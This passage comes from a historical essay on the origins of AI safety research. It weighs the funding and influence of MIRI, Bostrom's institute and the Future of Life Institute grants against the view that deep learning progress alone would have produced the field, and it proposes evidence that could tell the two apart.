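Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and the obstacles aren't independent. For example, a researcher with no framework will find it harder to get a grant.

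### What the network supplied

The case for the network is that it kept people working on the problem before universities or companies would pay for it. This didn't take much money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557. The annual budget of Bostrom's institute was about $1 million in 2013.

These sums paid for full-time staff who didn't have to satisfy a university department. The staff found readers, critics and recruits through LessWrong. Weld and Etzioni had called on other people to act, whereas Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem, so his institute's mission was to "just go do it".

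The meeting also shows how the network influenced *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and Steinhardt had come to argue with MIRI. Amodei doubted that having statistical parts nobody fully understood necessarily made a system dangerous, and Steinhardt doubted that engineers had to design for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser mentioned that Paul Christiano was developing a mathematical result from a MIRI workshop. Three years later, Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano wrote *Concrete Problems* with three others, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute had supported Christiano.

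That grant was part of the first large round of funding for the subject. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, about eight times MIRI's revenue the year before. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Russell had expected researchers to spend a few years producing a framework before government agencies would fund a full program, but a private donor provided money first.

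The demand for grants suggests that many researchers would have worked on AI safety earlier if someone had paid them. But the call for proposals also covered unemployment, privacy and legal liability for autonomous systems, so researchers could apply without being worried about losing control of AI. Researchers also tend to apply for whatever money is available.

### The case that deep learning would have been enough

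In 2012 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, suddenly improved image recognition. The rival explanation is that this progress would have led to a field of AI safety with or without Yudkowsky. Engineers who build capable systems run into failures, such as a robot that breaks vases, and companies have to fix them because customers won't buy a robot that does this.

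Amodei and colleagues give some support to this view. They thought researchers had done little study of side effects because these matter most for sophisticated agents in complicated environments, which had only recently become common. They also said that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that MIRI had done little on modern machine learning.

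The profession's change of attitude also fits this explanation. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the mostly skeptical AAAI panel in 2009 and signed the open letter in 2015. Russell and colleagues presented their research agenda as a continuation of that panel. Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that the reasons for postponing the subject were weaker than they had been five to ten years earlier, because AI was improving so quickly. But Horvitz and Selman had also been exposed to the network's arguments for six more years, and the letter was mild enough that people could sign it without fearing superintelligence.

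Even the network's funders took the rival explanation seriously. In its 2015 review, GiveWell acknowledged that others might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. But it argued that powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected and that a mature research field could take years to build.

Deep learning explains some parts of the field better than others. A company would probably have studied side effects anyway, because they show up in ordinary products. In 2015 it had less commercial reason to ask whether a future machine would resist shutdown, since no product was capable enough for this to matter. MIRI and Bostrom's institute were already working on that question.

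### Evidence that could separate the two

Judging by the institute's first 12 years, the network could do little more than keep a small group going while AI was weak. A case of capable AI without the network would be more informative, but it may not exist. Deep learning began advancing rapidly only about two years before the 2014 cut-off, so researchers had little time to respond to the new systems before hearing the network's ideas.

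Papers from those two years are therefore worth searching for. They would support the rival explanation if they showed machine learning researchers already writing about side effects or badly chosen rewards without receiving the network's grants, citing its work or acknowledging its help. The problem's return to planning in 2022 can't help decide between the explanations, because planners got it from a paper to which both the network and deep learning had contributed.

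Comparing the 37 projects that won grants in 2015 with proposals that only just missed out might provide a better test, since the two groups were probably similar beforehand. Suppose that 60% of the winners were still publishing on AI safety five years later. If 55% of the near misses were too, the money made little difference. If only 15% were, many of the winners probably stayed because of the grants. The comparison would not measure the effect of the network's ideas, because everyone who applied had already heard of the subject from the Future of Life Institute.
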